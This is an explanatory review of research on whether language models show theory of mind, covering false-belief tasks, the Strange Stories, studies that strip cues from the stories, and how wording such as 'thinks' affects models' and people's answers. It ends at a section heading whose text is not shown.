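# Language models' theory of mind when semantic cues are reduced: what the tests show about mental-state reasoning

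## Theory-of-mind tests in text and the cues they contain

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. For example, a person standing by a closed window uses it when a friend says it is hot and the person infers that the friend wants the window opened. The term dates from 1978, when the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. Many of the tests psychologists have since devised for children and adults are vignettes, short stories followed by a question about a character or an event.

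Text-based tests are easy to give to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Large models now answer many of these questions as well as people do. Researchers disagree about what that means, partly because they use "theory of mind" to mean different things. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish a model that gives the answers people give from a model that arrives at them by the same computation. They compare this to multiplication, where a lookup table can return the right product without multiplying anything. A correct answer about a character's belief may likewise come from mental-state inference, which uses a representation of what the character perceives, believes or wants. It may also come from a heuristic, a rule that links surface features of the text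 to an answer without representing any belief. How well a score distinguishes inference from heuristics depends on how the test is built.

### False-belief stories and their controls

In a false-belief task, a character's belief differs from reality. The best-known form is the unexpected-transfer story, often called the Sally–Anne test. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses a version in which John puts a cat in a basket, closes it and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves. When John comes home and wants to play with the cat, he will look in the basket because he did not see Mark move it. When asked where the character will look, children under about four tend to name the place where the object really is.

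The right answer is "basket", but a reader can reach it without thinking about John or who saw what, by following the rule "answer with the first place where the cat was put". To detect such rules, Kosinski paired each story with true-belief controls, matched versions in which the character's belief agrees with reality. The table compares the correct answers with those of two simple rules.

| Version of the story | Correct answer | Rule: first place the cat was put | Rule: where the cat is now |
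|---|---|---|---|
| John is away during the move | basket | basket (right) | box (wrong) |
| John watches the move | box | basket (wrong) | box (right) |
| Mark phones John and tells him | box | basket (wrong) | box (right) |
| Mark takes the cat out, then puts it back | basket | basket (right) | basket (right) |

The first-place rule passes the false-belief version and fails two of the three controls. Kosinski also ran every version with the box and the basket swapped. The swap can detect a model with a fixed preference for the word "basket", but not one that uses the first-place rule, because that rule's answers switch along with the locations.

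The choice of control therefore affects which shortcuts a test can rule out. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) used a true-belief control in which the second character moves a different object and leaves the original one where it was. As intended, this rules out a habit of naming the last location in the text. But a model that always names the first location would still get both the false-belief and true-belief versions right.

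In an unexpected-contents story, a misleading label creates the false belief. In Kosinski's example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside. She then phones a friend to say she has found a bag full of something, and the model must fill in the missing word, which should be "chocolate". The obvious shortcut is to repeat the label. This gives the wrong answer if Sam opens the bag before reading the label or if a cousin tells her what the bag holds, but it still gives the right answer in the control where the label is accurate.

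GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, chose correctly in all of these versions. It completed the sentence with "popcorn" at least 99.6 per cent of the time when the label was accurate or the cousin had called. When Sam had looked inside, it did so 88.5 per cent of the time and answered "chocolate" the rest. The label may still have influenced its answers in that version, but one story is too little evidence to tell.

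### The Strange Stories and their cues

A false-belief task usually has two candidate answers, whereas the Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994 for use with autistic people, ask for an explanation. The review *What Do You Have in Mind?* reports that Happé's set had 24 stories and six controls. In one story, a mother says "That's what I call politeness!" to a daughter who has shown no gratitude for a favourite meal. Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen (1999), in *The Strange Stories Test*, used 18 stories of nine types, including the lie, the white lie, the double bluff, sarcasm and persuasion. After each story they asked whether what the character said was true and why the character said it, and they recorded whether the explanation was physical or mental. If Emma holds up a banana and calls it a telephone, "because it is shaped like one" and "because she is pretending"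 are both correct, but the first explanation is physical and the second is mental.

*Revisiting the Strange Stories* (White, Hill and colleagues, 2009) prints eight of the stories with a scoring key from 0 to 2 points. In the first, Simon has stolen his brother Jim's ping-pong paddle and hidden it. Jim has searched everywhere except the cupboard and under Simon's bed, so he asks Simon which of the two it is. Simon says it is under the bed. Test-takers are asked why Jim will look in the cupboard. An answer earns two points if it refers to Jim knowing that Simon lies, and one point if it mentions only the facts, such as that Simon is a liar.

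The reader gets plenty of help. An inferential cue is any part of a text that makes the right answer easier to reach, and this short story has at least five sorts:

- *Repeated facts.* Simon is "a big liar" in the first sentence and "never tells the truth" in the second. Jim names the two hiding places twice over.
- *Named mental states.* The verb "knows" occurs three times with Jim as its subject, and Jim is also "very cross".
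- *Causal connectives.* "So" links Jim's anger to his going to find Simon, and "because" explains why only two places remain.
- *A familiar plot.* The known liar who must choose between two answers is a stock figure of riddles and children's books, and the listener who does the opposite of what the liar says comes with him.
- *World knowledge.* Readers already know that thieves conceal what they have taken and that people search for what they have lost. The plot calls this knowledge up without any need to spell it out.

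The question adds another cue by revealing that Jim will look in the cupboard, so the respondent only has to explain why. The story's second sentence states that Jim knows Simon never tells the truth, and copying that sentence would meet the criterion for two points. The story can still be a reasonable test for the people Happé had in mind, who might understand every sentence and yet give an explanation that did not fit the context. These cues are more worrying when testing language models, whose strength is using patterns in text, and researchers have since deleted such repeated and explanatory wording from the Strange Stories to see whether accuracy falls.

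People score high on the full versions, but not perfectly. In a pilot study by White and colleagues, 85 per cent of the 40 adults in the comparison group scored at least 12 out of 16. A model that loses a few points is therefore not necessarily doing worse than people, and any claim about cues needs human controls who read the same text.

### Kinds of model and ways of scoring them

How a language model was trained affects how it can be tested. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in ordinary text, so it may well follow a question with another question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and often on the preferences of human raters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate text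 about a problem before they respond.

One of the two main ways to score a model's behaviour uses probabilities. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can supply the story and an unfinished sentence, such as "John will look for the cat in the", and compare the probability of "basket" with that of "box". This suits base models, which need only continue the text. Researchers can also estimate these probabilities by sampling. Kosinski drew 1,000 completions of that sentence from GPT-4 and found "basket" in 99.4 per cent and "box" in 0.6 per cent. To decide whether the model passed, Kosinski had it produce its most likely continuation and checked the first word.

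The other method is to let the model write its own answer and have a person grade it. Strachan and colleagues gave five human coders a scoring guide for each test and had them double-code a fifth of the sessions. Initial agreement was above 95 per cent overall. It was lowest, at just over 88 per cent, on some of the Strange Stories responses, because open explanations are harder to grade than answers that name a location.

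The two methods can disagree about the same model. Preset completions leave out other answers the model might have given. In one of Kosinski's stories, a container held bullets or pills, and a model could answer that the detective expected to find "valuable evidence". That counted as an error, although it is not clearly wrong. A written answer may also start with the wrong word but go on to give the right explanation. Asked whether an ironic speaker believed their own words, the GPT models sometimes produced replies of the form "Yes, they did not believe that…". The human coders credited these replies because of the explanation, but a score based on the first word would have marked them wrong. The methods may disagree even more about a reasoning model, because a probability measured straight after the question leaves out the intermediate text on which the model's final answer would normally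 depend.

Caution also causes disagreement, because a model can rank the right answer above the others without committing to it in writing. Strachan and colleagues found a clear case of this in 2023.

### The first large comparisons

The two studies that framed the dispute tested models from 2023 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced all of them. The older models' scores are outdated, but researchers still use the arguments about how to interpret them.

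Kosinski's study circulated from February 2023 and appeared in a journal in November 2024. It tested eleven models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, on 40 tasks, half transfer and half contents. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories so that models could not answer by recalling published ones. Each task consisted of a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four. Models answered two questions about each of these eight stories, one about the facts and one about the belief. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 answers right, which random guessing between two words would achieve about once in 65,000 attempts.

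GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks: 90 per cent of the contents tasks and 60 per cent of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compared this with the average six-year-old in a meta-analysis of 178 studies. The comparison is loose because studies of children seldom require 16 correct answers in a row, though the stricter rule works against the model. An older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, solved 90 per cent of the tasks in their original form, but only 60 per cent after they were reworded and 20 per cent once true-belief controls were also added. Most of its apparent success had not depended on what the character knew. The same two changes lowered GPT-4's score only from 95 to 75 per cent.

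Kosinski thought surface patterns were unlikely to produce the right answers across all eight versions of a story, and suggested that an ability like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of training on language. This argument is stronger against a single simple rule than against a collection of them. The controls also contain cues, such as the statement that John believes Mark, which ends the version in which Mark phones him. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, replied that Kosinski's controls should be extended to test other explanations, such as associative learning. Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) had already reported failures on slightly altered versions of the stories.

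Strachan and colleagues widened the comparison to five tests and 1,907 human participants, about 250 of whom took the main battery while the rest took follow-up tests. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open-weight LLaMA2-70B each took every test 15 times, in separate sessions. People and models were all almost perfect on false belief. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but lower on faux pas. LLaMA2, otherwise the weakest of the three models, scored higher than people on faux pas.

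A faux pas story describes someone who gives offence without knowing a relevant fact. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house, and Lisa visits and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. Every story has a question like this, and the correct answer is always "no". GPT-4 usually replied that the story did not make this clear. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. They concluded that GPT-4 had made the inference but held back from committing to it.

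But if "no" is always the correct answer, a model that attributes ignorance to everybody would also do well on the test. So the researchers wrote new stories with three endings each. In one, Amanda meets Michael, a former classmate, at a school reunion. She either complains to him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry, which implies that she has not recognised him; asks whether he still writes poetry, which implies that she has; or asks where the bar is, which implies neither. People's answers shifted in the expected direction across the three endings, and so did those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. LLaMA2 said "didn't know" more often after the faux pas than after the neutral remark, but its answers did not differ reliably between the neutral remark and the one that implied knowledge. It also reported, in every version of every story, that somebody had said something they should not have. Its lead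 over the human participants on the original test probably reflected a bias towards attributing ignorance, which that test could not detect.

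## Stripping repeated and explanatory text from the stories

In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models need the cues in Strange Stories by deleting them and asking the same questions again. They gave 34 stories to five language models and 30 university students. Without the cues, three small models did much worse, while the students and GPT-4o, the largest model in the study, did only slightly worse. The researchers concluded that the weaker models may rely on shortcuts and that GPT-4o may have abilities like theory of mind. Their data show fairly clearly that the small models depended on the cues. The evidence that GPT-4o matched people is weaker, and the analysis cannot show whether the small models had trouble reasoning about mental states or with inference in general.

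### Stories about minds and their controls

A reader may explain a character's behaviour wrongly because they have trouble reasoning about mental states or because they have trouble understanding the text. White and colleagues designed their materials to separate these two causes. They used five sets of eight passages, which all require sentence comprehension but differ in what else they require.

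| Passage | Example question | Reasoning about mental states | Thinking about people | Thinking about people or animals | Combining sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-state story | Why did the prisoner say that? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Human story | Why does only Bob go on the rollercoaster? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Animal story | Why do the penguins keep changing places? | no | no | yes | yes |
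| Nature story | Why did the fountain spout water? | no | no | no | yes |
| Unlinked sentences | Why did Tommy get out of bed? | no | no | no | no |

To explain why only Bob rides the rollercoaster, for instance, a reader has to combine a sign about minimum height with an earlier sentence about the two boys' heights, but doesn't have to consider anyone's beliefs.

White and colleagues matched the four sets of stories for difficulty in a separate sample of typically developing children. They then tested 45 children with autism, 15 of whom had done poorly on other theory-of-mind tasks. Those 15 scored below a comparison group on the mental-state, human and animal stories, and the gap was widest on the mental-state stories. The two groups did not differ reliably on the nature stories or the unlinked sentences, so the children could evidently follow the texts. White and colleagues suggested that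 readers may think about minds in the human and animal stories even though the questions do not require it.

Babarczy and colleagues reused the eight mental-state stories, the eight animal stories and twelve physical-state stories. In one physical-state story, a burglar steps carefully over an alarm beam, then treads on something soft. It screeches and runs out, and the alarm sounds. Explaining why the alarm sounds requires reasoning about cause and effect, but not about what anyone believes.

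Readers may already know why real animals behave as they do, so the researchers added six stories about invented animals. "Floots", for example, are nimble animals that get drowsy as they climb to where the air is thin. Scavengers that climb badly often feast on floots without hunting, and the reader has to explain how, presumably by working out that the drowsy floots fall.

### The captured soldier

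One of the mental-state stories is a double bluff, in which someone tells the truth expecting the listener to take it for a lie. The Red army has captured a soldier of the Blue army and wants to know where his army's tanks are. The captors know that the tanks are either by the sea or in the mountains, and that the prisoner will lie to save his army. The tanks are really in the mountains, and the test question is why the prisoner tells his captors so when they ask.

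An answer gets two points if it explains that the captors will not believe the prisoner and will look in the other place, or if it mentions a double bluff. It gets one point if it mentions only that he wants to save the tanks or mislead the enemy. It gets no points if it gives a motive that misses the double bluff, such as fear.

The full text supplies much of this. It describes the prisoner's resistance in three ways: he will not want to tell, he will want to save his army, and he will not let the captors find his tanks. A respondent can earn one point just by repeating that he wants to save his army's tanks. The second point requires a further step, but the text helps there too, because it explicitly includes the captors' expectation that he will lie.

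Babarczy and colleagues shortened the stories by hand, in stages. They first removed repeated information, then other leading features, including explicit mentions of mental states and words that signal cause and effect. They left the questions unchanged, and they report results only for the most reduced version.

In the soldier story, the deletions include the words "They know that" before the statement that the prisoner will not want to tell. Without those words, the reader has to infer what the captors expect, and a two-point answer must mention that expectation.

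A deletion can also change which answer the text supports. If applied strictly, the researchers' rules would remove the prisoner's wish to save his army and the "so" that connects this wish to lying. The story would then describe a prisoner who tells his captors the truth when they ask where the tanks are. "He was scared" would be a sensible explanation, but it would still score zero. A model that lost points on such a story might have understood it correctly. Only the answers of people who read the same reduced text can show whether this happened often.

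### How the models and the students took the test

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o over the internet and ran three small models on a personal computer. These were Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Meta's LLaMA 3.1, with 8 billion, and Microsoft's Phi 3, with 14 billion. The small models were almost certainly compressed, because the computer had 16 gigabytes of memory and 14 billion parameters at the usual 16 bits each take up 28 gigabytes. Compression may have made them less accurate.

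Each model answered every version of every story five times and was told to include its reasoning. The students were native Hungarian speakers with advanced certificates in English. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, one for the full stories, one for the reduced stories and one for stories with distracting facts. A human rater scored all the answers from 0 to 2.

### Accuracy after the deletions

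Babarczy and colleagues analysed the scores with a cumulative link model, a statistical model for ordered categories. It estimates the log odds of scoring two points rather than fewer, and of scoring at least one point rather than none. The model assumes that a change to the text shifts both log odds by the same amount, and it allows for differences in difficulty between stories and in ability between test-takers.

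The table gives the change in log odds from the full stories to each other version. A change of d multiplies the odds by e to the power d.

| Test-taker | Reduced text: change in log odds | Odds multiplied by | Distracting text: change in log odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | −2.08 | 0.12 | −1.51 | 0.22 |
| Phi 3 | −1.70 | 0.18 | −1.00 | 0.37 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | −1.53 | 0.22 | −1.21 | 0.30 |
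| GPT-3.5 | −0.95 | 0.39 | −0.72 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | −0.62 | 0.54 | −0.41 | 0.66 |
| Students | −0.25 | 0.78 | −1.12 | 0.33 |

Gemma 2's odds of a higher score fell to about an eighth of what they had been, and the students' odds fell to about 0.78 times what they had been. If a test-taker had a 90 per cent chance of full marks on a full story (odds of nine to one), a drop like Gemma 2's would reduce that chance to about 53 per cent, a drop like GPT-4o's to 83 per cent, and a drop like the students' to 88 per cent.

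The losses of GPT-3.5 and the three small models were statistically significant, while those of GPT-4o and the students were not. The small models also lost significantly more than the students did, by 1.83 for Gemma 2, 1.45 for Phi 3 and 1.28 for LLaMA 3.1.

Gemma 2 did better than GPT-3.5 on the full stories but worse after the deletions. Combining the study's coefficients gives estimates of 0.78 for Gemma 2 and 0.22 for GPT-3.5 on the full stories, where zero is the average over all test-takers and versions. On the reduced stories, the estimates are −1.30 for Gemma 2 and −0.73 for GPT-3.5.

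Size alone does not explain the pattern. Phi 3 is about 50% larger than Gemma 2, but its estimated level is lower on all three versions. The models also differ in developer and training, and five models are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

The students did only slightly worse on the reduced stories, which is the best evidence that these stories still support the expected answers. If the deletions had often removed the grounds for those answers, the students should have done worse than they did. But the check is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the students' change runs from about −0.76 to 0.26, so their odds could have fallen by half. The right answer could also have changed in a few of the 34 stories without much effect on the average.

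### How closely GPT-4o matched the students

GPT-4o lost 0.37 more than the students, with a standard error of 0.46 and a 95 per cent interval from about −1.27 to 0.53. At the low end, GPT-4o's odds would be just over a quarter of what they would have been if it had lost only as much as the students, while at the high end the deletions would have hurt GPT-4o less than they hurt the students. Babarczy and colleagues therefore detected no difference in vulnerability, but they did not show that GPT-4o and people are equally robust. To show that, they would have needed to define a range of differences small enough to ignore and find that the whole interval fell inside it.

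GPT-4o's score after the deletions is more impressive than the change in its score. By the same coefficients, it scored 2.03 on the original stories, above the students' 1.50, and 1.40 on the reduced stories, about level with the students' 1.25.

The interval is wide partly because the scores were very high. Over all three versions, GPT-4o and the students averaged at least 1.84 out of 2 on the animal, physical-state and mental-state stories. With so few errors, a small loss is hard to measure. Scores were also very high in *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), where GPT-4 and Llama3-70b answered every Strange Stories question correctly, although the same two models also graded the answers.

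Only the stories about invented animals left much room for improvement. The students averaged 1.52 on these and GPT-4o averaged 1.43. A drop in scores would be easiest to see here, but the averages combine all three versions, so they don't show whether the deletions lowered scores.

Babarczy and colleagues make two incompatible statements about GPT-3.5. In the results, they call both GPT models "just as resilient as humans", but in the conclusion they list GPT-3.5 among the models that were significantly more vulnerable than the human controls. Their direct comparison supports neither statement. GPT-3.5 lost 0.70 more than the students, with an interval from about −1.44 to 0.04 and a p-value of .136 after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-3.5's own loss was significant and the students' was not, but this doesn't establish a difference between them, because two such results can easily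 occur when the underlying losses are similar.

In 2025 Bujka, Lukács and colleagues presented an earlier, shorter conference version under the same title, apparently with the same students. They described four levels of deletion where the later paper has three. They used a linear model, which treats every one-point step as equal, and entered all the students as a single test-taker. Only Gemma 2, LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3 scored significantly lower without the cues, and distracting facts had no significant effect on any test-taker. On the full stories, Gemma 2 did not differ significantly from the students. Both methods therefore show a drop for the three small models, but the drop for GPT-3.5 and the effect of distraction depend on the choice of method.

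Both analyses of the deletions use five runs per model. The 2026 paper treats these runs as five participants, but they are repeated samples from one model and probably vary less than five people would. The resulting standard errors indicate how much the same model's results would vary if the researchers tested it again, but they are little help in predicting how another model of its size would do. The similarity of the runs may also have inflated the effect sizes for overall performance, which put GPT-3.5 at 2.1 standard deviations below the students and Phi 3 at 3.4.

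The human benchmark may be too low. The students read in a second language. When they were ready to answer, they moved to a new screen with the question and a text box, so they apparently typed their explanations from memory, whereas a model has the whole story available as it writes. The instruction to include reasoning may also have led the models to write longer answers, which gave them more chances to mention the point that earns full marks.

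Grading adds uncertainty. White and colleagues had two people, one of whom did not know which group each child belonged to, score the same answers. Their agreement was good, at .89 in the pilot study and .81 in the main one, where 1 is complete agreement. With a single rater, we can't tell how much of a small difference between GPT-4o and the students comes from the grading.

### Distracting facts

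Babarczy and colleagues made the distracting version by adding two pieces of information to each full story, one about the main character or object and one about something else prominent in the text. The students' odds of a higher score fell to about a third. Their loss of 1.12 was similar to those of LLaMA 3.1 and Phi 3. GPT-4o had the smallest loss, at 0.41, but no model's loss differed significantly from the students'.

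The researchers write that deletion had a much stronger effect overall than distraction, comparing coefficients of −0.46 and −0.27, which measure distance from the average of the three versions. Measured from the full stories, the average changes are fairly close, at −1.19 and −1.00. More strikingly, the small models lost more from missing cues than from extra facts, while the students lost much more from the extra facts.

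The additions to the soldier story suggest one reason. The prisoner now has a serious concussion, and the Blue army's tanks can relocate very quickly. Either fact could explain why he tells the truth, since he may be confused or may expect the tanks to be gone by the time anyone arrives. A student who gave either explanation would have used the text sensibly but missed the double bluff. If other stories have similar additions, part of the loss under distraction comes from rival explanations rather than a failure to ignore irrelevant details.

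Babarczy and colleagues count the models' drop in performance under distraction as further evidence that the models use strategies that depend on cues. That is hard to maintain because people's performance dropped as much. The deletions are better evidence because they affected the small models and the students differently.

### New stories in place of familiar ones

Deleting cues leaves the plot intact, and a model may have memorized it. The captured-soldier story has been in use for decades, and the benchmark *CogToM* (2026) includes a version with the armies reversed. If the story appeared often enough in a model's training data, the model could explain the reduced version from memory. GPT-4o's good result does not rule this out.

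Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, changed the plots instead. The study, which is also a chapter of van Dijk (2025), *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, tested eleven models (four base and seven instruction-tuned) with seven Strange Stories. In one, a girl who wants a rabbit for Christmas unwraps a pile of books and says she is happy with them. Test-takers had to say whether what she said was true and why she said it.

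The researchers gave the models each story in three forms: the original, a version with superficial changes such as new names and objects, and a new scenario that kept only the phenomenon being tested, such as irony. Two expert raters agreed on a score for each explanation.

The changes had almost no effect on the scores of the larger instruction-tuned models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2). They lowered the scores of the two smaller ones, FLAN-T5 and Falcon-7B-instruct, much more. Most base models' scores changed little, but base models generally scored below the children except on the hardest stories. Although the study included children aged 7 to 10, only the 37 aged 7 and 8 took the Strange Stories. These children had to read from a screen and type their explanations, which may have lowered their scores.

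Small instruction-tuned models were thus fragile under both kinds of change. GPT-3.5 coped well with new plots but lost accuracy when Babarczy and colleagues removed the cues, possibly because it relied less on remembering particular stories than on the explanatory text within them, which Van Duijn and colleagues did not set out to remove from their new scenarios. However, the two studies differ in their stories and scoring, so this remains a guess. A better test would use new stories with the cues removed.

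The models that were robust on the Strange Stories were not robust on false-belief stories. Van Duijn and colleagues included a second-order task, which asks what one character thinks another character believes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the children on the original story, but on a completely new scenario they fell well below the children's average, which was only 0.23 out of 1. The researchers suggest that books and online forums contain plenty of irony, jokes and misunderstandings, but give models less access to the reasoning about behaviour in a situation that false-belief stories require.

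Success on altered stories also needs scrutiny. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2024), a short follow-up by members of the group that combined stories with images, mentions "surprisingly strong results on heavily obfuscated stories" and treats them as a reason to examine the tests more critically. If a model can answer when the story is barely legible, the question or the picture may reveal the answer.

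### Trouble with minds or with inference in general

Babarczy and colleagues pooled all four types of story when they measured the effect of the deletions. Only eight of the 34 stories ask about a human character's mental state, so the losses in the table could come largely from the other 26, such as those about burglar alarms and floots. White and colleagues' design suggests comparing losses on the mental-state stories with losses on equally difficult physical-state stories. Larger losses on the mental-state stories would indicate a particular weakness in reasoning about minds, while similar losses on both would point to a general difficulty in drawing conclusions from sparse text.

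The paper compares the story types only with the three versions combined. The students and GPT-4o did about equally well on mental-state and physical-state stories, while the other four models did worse on the mental-state ones. This may mean that those four models have particular difficulty reasoning about minds, but White and colleagues had matched the stories for children, and stories that are equally hard for children may not be equally hard for language models. The hardest stories were about invented animals. If people think about minds even when they read a physical-state story about a burglar, the physical-state stories are not a pure control for people either.

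Van Duijn and colleagues used a more closely matched control in a third test, the Imposing Memory test, which they also gave to 36 children aged 9 and 10. Some of its true-or-false questions concern nested mental states, such as whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where a shop was. Others require the reader to remember a matching number of plain facts. The children's scores dropped once a question nested one mental state inside another, while their memory for facts mostly stayed high. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models scored below the children on both kinds of question, so their difficulties were not limited to reasoning about mental states. The exception was GPT-4, which did well on both.

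Computer-generated stories give researchers tighter control over what happens and who sees it. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses them to pair theory-of-mind tasks with tasks that require a model to track the state of the world but not anyone's beliefs. Most models were more accurate on the tasks about the world. Tracking beliefs therefore does seem to add its own difficulty for many models, but the small models in the Strange Stories experiment may have lost points for another reason.

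GPT-4o is no longer a frontier model, so its result does not show how the models of late 2026 would perform. A more recent experiment, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), added a cue instead of removing one. The models had to make strategic choices that depended on what the players in a scenario knew. They did much better when the researchers listed each player's knowledge explicitly, although the standard scenarios contained the same information. The weakest models did not benefit, perhaps because they could not choose well even with a complete list.

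In the same experiment, the models did worse when the researchers added changes in what the players knew, but not when they added other events. The added length alone therefore did not cause the drop. The models had particular trouble keeping track of knowledge without writing out intermediate steps.

Before acting, reasoning models typically restated what each player knew, and so produced the helpful list themselves. This fits *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which interprets such models' gains as greater robustness in finding the right solution rather than a new form of theory-of-mind reasoning. Restating also complicates any test that deletes text, because a model that writes before it answers can restore what the researchers removed, for instance by noting that the captors will expect the prisoner to lie. Babarczy and colleagues asked all five of their models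 to include their reasoning, so the weaker ones could have done this too, but they still lost accuracy.

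## Words such as "thinks" as cues to a false belief

Babarczy and colleagues removed several kinds of cue at once, so their results cannot show how much any single word matters. Other researchers have varied only the wording of the last sentence in a false-belief story. Most language models are more likely to name the place where Sean left the book when that sentence begins "Sean thinks the book is in the" than when it begins "Sean goes to get the book from the". This tendency, which people share, makes the models more accurate if Sean didn't see the book being moved and less accurate if he did. Two of the largest models that researchers examined closely were less accurate on average with "thinks" than without it.

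### One story in sixteen versions

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote twelve new stories for the test in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, so that the model could not have seen them in training. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and picks up a sweater from a basket. Anna comes in and moves the book from the box to the basket. In the false-belief version, Sean is in the kitchen when she moves it, while in the true-belief version he watches her and then goes to the kitchen. In both versions he comes back wanting to read, and the story stops partway through its last sentence, where the model or human participant has to supply the next word.

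The last sentence is either an explicit probe, which mentions what Sean thinks ("Sean thinks the book is in the"), or an implicit probe, which describes only what he does ("Sean goes to get the book from the"). For both, the right answer is "box" if Sean missed the move and "basket" if he saw it.

Trott and colleagues also varied which location the story mentions first and which it mentions last, and mentioned each location exactly twice. Two belief conditions, two probes, two first mentions and two last mentions make 16 versions of each story, or 192 passages. Because of this balance, several simple rules do no better than guessing on average across the two belief conditions.

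| Rule | Correct on false belief | Correct on true belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the location mentioned first | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Name the location mentioned last | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Name the place where the object started | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Name the place where the object is now | 0% | 100% | 50% |

As in Kosinski's test, a high score on the false-belief passages alone is weak evidence of theory of mind. But the design does not exclude every shortcut. In Sean's story, "watches" appears when his belief is true and "while he is away" appears when it is false, so a model could link those phrases to the two answers without representing what Sean believes.

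For comparison, the researchers recruited 1,156 people online, and each completed one passage. They then asked the participants where the object had been at the start and end of the story. They excluded 513 people who got either question wrong, 13 who were not native English speakers and 17 who completed the sentence with some other word. Of the remaining 613, 82.7 per cent completed the passage correctly.

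That benchmark depends heavily on the exclusions. Among participants who named one of the two locations, including those who failed the check questions, accuracy was 73.1 per cent. Most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that many of these people were not paying attention, so the higher benchmark is probably the better estimate of careful readers' accuracy. But the comparison favours people a little, because GPT-3, the OpenAI model in the study, answered both check questions correctly on only 86 per cent of the items, and the researchers apparently kept the rest in its score.

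GPT-3 gave the right location a higher probability than the wrong one in 74.5 per cent of the passages. It leaned towards the object's starting location after "thinks" and towards its current location after "goes to get". The log odds of the starting location were an estimated 2.93 higher with "thinks", which multiplies the odds by about 19. GPT-3 also made a sharper distinction between characters who had seen the object moved and characters who had not when the probe was "goes to get".

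### Results from 41 open-weight models

Results from one model are weak evidence about language models in general, and OpenAI has since withdrawn this one. In a larger study, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

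The researchers classed 14 of the 41 models as sensitive to what the character knew, meaning that each model's log odds shifted reliably between the false-belief and true-belief versions, after a correction for running 41 tests. All 14 shifted in the right direction. This criterion is easy to meet, because a model can become somewhat less confident in "box" when Sean watches the move and still prefer "box".

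The 41 models did less well on accuracy, averaging 56.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 per cent, about the same as GPT-3 and 8 percentage points below the human participants.

Larger models did better, by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant effect after accounting for size. If the trend continued in a straight line, a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would do as well as people, but other results in the study make this doubtful. OLMo 2 13B did better than models more than twice its size. The researchers also tested seven larger models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families, with up to 72 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8 to 73.4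 per cent.

The format of the task does not explain the gap either. Instruction-tuned models are trained to answer questions, so the researchers also asked 21 of them directly, with questions such as "Where does David think the wine is?" Average accuracy rose only from 59.4 to 62 per cent, and the best models did not improve.

The researchers then tested whether the patterns that models learn from text could account for people's answers. They used each model's log odds to predict the human responses, then checked whether the predictions improved when they also included whether the character had seen the move. The predictions improved for every model, so people evidently made more use of this information than any of the models did.

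People were more likely to name the starting location after "thinks" than after the implicit probe. "Thinks" multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.8, which corresponds to a coefficient of −1.02 in log odds. (The sign is negative because the researchers measured the change from "thinks" to the implicit probe.) The models' median coefficient was −1.08, and the human coefficient was at the 49th percentile of the models' coefficients.

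Suppose someone answers 80 per cent of the false-belief passages and 80 per cent of the true-belief passages correctly with the implicit probe. The same shift would raise their accuracy on false belief to about 92 per cent and lower it on true belief to about 59 per cent. Their average would fall from 80 to about 75 per cent, even though they followed the story just as well.

Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to text could in principle explain why "thinks" influences people as much as it does, but not how well people keep track of who saw what. The evidence for the first claim is suggestive at best. The models' coefficients ranged from −11.67 to 1.5, so almost any plausible human result would have fallen within that range. The human coefficient is very close to the models' median, which is stronger evidence, but people could have acquired the same bias in some other way.

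### Why "thinks" suggests that someone is wrong

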